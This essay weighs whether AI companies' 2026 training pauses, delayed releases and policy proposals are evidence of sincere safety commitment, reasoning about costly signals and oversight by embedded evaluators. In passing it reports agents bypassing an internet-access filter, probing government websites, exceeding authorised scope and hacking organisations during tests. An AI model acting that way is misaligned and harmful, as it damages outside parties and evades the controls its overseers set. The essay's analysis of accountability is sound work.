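But the attack was already public, and another one could have brought lawsuits or a ban. A company that cared only about money would probably have paused too. If 19 in 20 sincere companies and 16 in 20 insincere ones would pause in that position, the pause raises the probability that the company is sincere from 50 to only 54 per cent.

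The September pause may have had a less alarming trigger. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced it to an agent that got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Outsiders might never have heard about the chatbot, so a company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment could have fixed the filter and carried on. The Associated Press, however, linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If that was the cause, this pause is hardly better evidence than the August one.

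How OpenAI restarts training may be more informative than the fact that it stopped. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A company under public pressure wants to restart as soon as it can defend doing so. If it cares about the danger, it also wants to know whether the new safeguards work.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore gave up a flagship product over a problem it had found itself. But few businesses want to buy an agent that takes unauthorised actions, so the model may simply have been a bad product. A better test would be whether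 OpenAI held back a model that served its customers perfectly but endangered people who had never used it, because that decision would protect only people who pay OpenAI nothing.

### Anthropic and Mythos

Anthropic's August pause is open to the same doubt as OpenAI's. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The July announcement is better evidence of commitment than the pause. According to KTVU, Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and the three organisations might never have traced them to Claude. But after OpenAI's admission, other people were looking for such cases, and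 staying silent had become risky.

The restricted release of Mythos came before any of these incidents. Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). In October, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had kept Mythos off the general market for half of that time.

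Part of the four months was probably not a sacrifice, because any company needs time to test a finished model. The decision may also have been good publicity for Mythos, since "too dangerous to release" is a good advertisement. Anthropic also had reason to fear the government. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and that the White House shut down its flagship models in June, after Anthropic had released them. Even so, a company that cared only about money would have been tempted to sell the best model in the world while nobody else had one. The Mythos decision is therefore better evidence of commitment than a pause in the weeks after a public break-in.

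### Six weeks, announced after a share sale

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than a hundred other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models but kept updating the models it already sold.

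Using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. But even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks in a year, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress that year as it would have at the earlier speed.

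In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blogger objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blogger still believes there was a delay, because the company had already mentioned one of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would have carried legal risk.

The prospectus and the timing of the delay also count slightly against the suspicion that it was a stunt to help sell shares. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors, an unlikely place to promote it, and warned that safety measures could slow the company down relative to its competitors. It chose the delay shortly before asking investors for money, when it could expect some of them to dislike it, and went on to raise $81 billion on 19 November. The evidence for sincerity would be stronger if Anthropic had not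 been free to present the same delay to the public as an act of leadership eleven days after the sale.

The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of that announcement. The blogger points out that index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. In any case, the evidence about Anthropic's sincerity is what it expected when it made the decision, not how investors reacted. If companies learn from this that investors reward a delay, the next delay will be weaker evidence of sincerity.

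Anthropic had other reasons to delay. One was to make its models' weights, its most valuable property, harder to steal. It was also preparing for new laws. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the Democrats, whose leaders had called for an AI bill, would take control of both houses of Congress in January. In his essay, Amodei proposed a law that would bar companies from using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version for itself, with exemptions for work on safety and security. A company that expects regulation has a reason to adopt a milder rule early and to help write the law.

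In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was frightening people into passing laws that would suit it. Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that, after many years of weighing what companies say, he thought Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He may well be right about the leaders, but whether the company would have delayed depends on how its procedures handled their concern. As with Firm F's late computers, the question is whether the safety work would have been reason enough to delay without the prospectus, the thief or the new Congress.

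OpenAI answered the same day with a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, and said OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if building it meant losing human control. UA.News observes that they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei similarly promised in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. Such promises are weak evidence of a company's commitment until it has to act on them.

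### Google and Meta

Google and Meta had similar incidents but publicly gave up less. KTVU's list of incidents includes three companies that Google's Gemini hacked in May during a test. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. A disclosure that follows a reporter's question is poor evidence of sincerity, because the story may have been about to come out anyway. The four months of silence are some evidence against sincerity. Twelve days after the disclosure, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Like the Mythos restriction, this could have been caution, but it could also have been due to a shortage of computers. A company also gives up little by staging a launch if everyone gets the model soon afterwards.

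In August, Meta's model Muse broke into another company's systems during a test, and Meta blamed a mistake by the firm running the test. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse release over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He was arguing that the industry did not need to slow down together, and the delay supported his case that companies could manage safety on their own. A publicly known failure had again prompted the delay.

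Another of Meta's decisions looked like a concession but saved the company money. According to thezvi, Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its campaign on AI in the midterm elections. He treats this as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing strength. A company might spend less on fighting safety laws because it has come to want them, or because it expects to lose.

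### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, two people drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decisions. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the company's response to a row over a leaked draft bill. He listed nine things that made him ask what kind of company it was. thezvi reproduces the list.

Four of the nine were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. The next two were the dropped pledge to pause and the weaker compliance framework. Calvin also listed a letter to Congress, later walked back by Anthropic, that attributed Claude's break-ins to a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals. The last two were a comment that "you can't do safety from second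 place" and the draft bill itself.

Amodei replied two days later. He first listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money or put it at risk. He then called the four items about speed on Calvin's list ordinary business, and said they predated his call to slow down. He defended the changes to Anthropic's policies, and conceded that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. The table below lists Amodei's nine decisions. The last column gives a selfish motive that a critic might propose for each, and does not come from Amodei.

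| Decision | Cost, by Amodei's account | A possible selfish motive |
|---|---|---|
| Backed SB 53 and argued for a stronger version | Political danger while regulation was unpopular | A law close to what it already did |
| Strict filters on biological questions | Frustrated biologists; competitors advertise looser filters | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Held Mythos back until June | Much of a lead of several months | Publicity |
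| Called in June for government power to block models | Intense attacks | The power would also bind competitors |
| Public stand against the Pentagon in February | Could have badly damaged the company | Admiration from staff and customers |
| Supported limits on chip exports to China | Trouble with partners it depends on | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Lost sales | Fewer chances to copy its models |
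| Long public reports on risks | Staff time and effort | Reminding buyers how powerful the models are |
| Gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The value of the stock | Goodwill before a share sale |

Amodei pointed out that anybody could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision, and such motives are indeed easy to find. But if a critic attributes every release to greed and every delay to publicity, no decision could be evidence against the critic's theory, and so no decision can be evidence for it either.

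But a defender can just as easily find a good motive for everything on Calvin's list. Amodei's strategy, the "race to the top", is to show that a leading company can behave responsibly, so that others have to copy it. On that theory, buying $500 billion of computing power serves safety by keeping Anthropic ahead, and delaying a model serves safety by setting an example. A defence that explains every decision this way has the same weakness as the critic's argument. Each side has to say which decisions its theory makes more likely than the other side's does.

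The existence of Anthropic's biological filters proves little about its sincerity, because an insincere company would also fear blame for an attack. But Anthropic's competitors presumably fear blame too, and according to Amodei, they use their looser filters as a selling point against Anthropic. If he is right, fear of blame alone does not seem to explain why Anthropic's filters are stricter. Outsiders can check his claim by putting the same harmless biology questions to several companies' models.

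Counting the nine items on one list against the nine on the other would be a mistake. The two decisions about China could both come from a single view of the country, and backing SB 53 and asking for a power to block models could both come from a wish for regulation, so each pair may be little more than one piece of evidence. Amodei and Calvin also chose their own examples, so we can't tell from Amodei's list how many costly precautions Anthropic considered and rejected, or from Calvin's how many dangerous shortcuts it refused.

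thezvi thinks that these decisions did cost Anthropic a good deal, and that none was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other considerations forced the company's hand, in ways that the public could not see. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests one source of pressure. Many of Anthropic's staff hold strong views about doing good, so the company has to appear to share those views if it wants to keep them. Amodei describes using the same pressure on his competitors. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies soon take much more interest in the practice.

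If responsible practices attract staff and customers in a race to the top, they cost less, and companies that don't care about safety will adopt them too. The public may be better protected, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which companies would keep the practices if doing so were no longer profitable.

So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company which builds superintelligence because it can't stop others from doing so has an even greater duty to do everything in its power to change that situation. He complains that Amodei changed the subject in September when an interviewer asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. A plain yes could have been costly, because it might have frightened investors two months before the share sale. In June, though, Amodei had asked for changes to the situation by calling for mandatory testing and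 a power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. He told a critic in August that his public messages were about equally balanced between risks and benefits, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026).

### A bill that few people were meant to read

In October, somebody leaked a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Drafting a bill costs a large company very little, but people are usually more candid with a small audience, so a private draft can be a useful check on what a company asks for in public.

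Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to four criticisms, including one about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted pre-emption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that it would revise the wording to leave the states more room. thezvi answered that the draft fell far short of such a standard. Calvin read the draft as preventing states from blocking dangerous models.

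Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Critics also said this demanded too much proof from the department. Cimino wanted a meaningful standard to guard against abuse, but agreed that the power would be useless if the standard were too high. thezvi thinks the government has to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. The White House had shut down Anthropic's models in June without any settled procedure, so Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting a judge involved. It could also reasonably think that such a power needs a judge.

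Critics also thought the danger threshold, which Anthropic took from Californian law, was too high. thezvi objected that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered it, since it did not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The last criticism was that the draft had not caught up with the summer's incidents. Cimino replied in part that, separately from the threshold, the draft required companies to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. He also pointed out that it let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. thezvi called this a big improvement, but judged the draft weaker overall than the existing bill it was based on.

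The internal-use clause is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. It would regulate the internal use that gives Anthropic its lead, and few outsiders would have noticed if the company had left it out. The pre-emption clause counts against Anthropic, because in public the company had demanded a lot in return for overriding state laws, and in private it seems to have offered to accept less. Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves states free to make their own laws, and a sincere company may well ask for what can pass. thezvi replies that a company which opens with a compromise has told everyone that it will accept one.

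At the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. The next version of the proposal that Anthropic gives Congress should show whether he had listened to the critics or was repairing the damage.

### Decisions with no audience

A costly decision is most informative when the company did not expect anyone to hear of it. Suppose Firm F abandons a profitable product because it might help poisoners, and tells nobody. Perhaps only four in ten sincere companies would give up that much profit, and perhaps one in twenty insincere ones, because a secret decision earns them no goodwill. Somebody who started from even odds and then found out should think Firm F 89 per cent likely to be sincere, which makes this decision as strong a piece of evidence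 as the three independent delays together.

In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. Anthropic was then a small company without a product, so it had no scandal to recover from or share sale to prepare for that could explain the delay. But the account comes from Amodei, years later, when the story helped the company's reputation, which weakens it as evidence. Notes from the meeting where Anthropic decided to wait would be much stronger evidence.

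Decisions that a company makes without outside pressure are useful for a similar reason. If it stops training when its own testers find a problem that no newspaper or regulator knows about, public pressure can't explain the decision. If the company expected investors to dislike a decision, a wish to please them can't explain it either, provided there is a record of what the company expected. A memo warning that a delay would lower the share price would be good evidence even if the price then rose.

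Outsiders can't usually see any of this, which is one reason to want the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator could settle several of the disputes above, such as when Anthropic originally planned to start pre-training, or whether the engineers who moved to safety work stayed there. She could also see who decides what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule, a decision that would otherwise be Anthropic's alone. And she could count how often a company considered a delay and decided against it, which no company is likely to publish.

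thezvi writes that the evaluators have not been getting the full access that the companies promised, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. That is a legitimate reason, but it can cover a great deal. It also matters who chooses the evaluator. Cimino said Anthropic was still looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks whoever is likely to be kindest. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, so it is some evidence that an invited reviewer can publish unwelcome results. Investors, however, may have been delighted to read it.

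A company may also behave better because it knows an evaluator is watching. That is good for the public, but the evaluator then never sees what the company would do unobserved. She would learn more from old minutes, budgets and messages, written before anyone at the company expected an outsider to read them.
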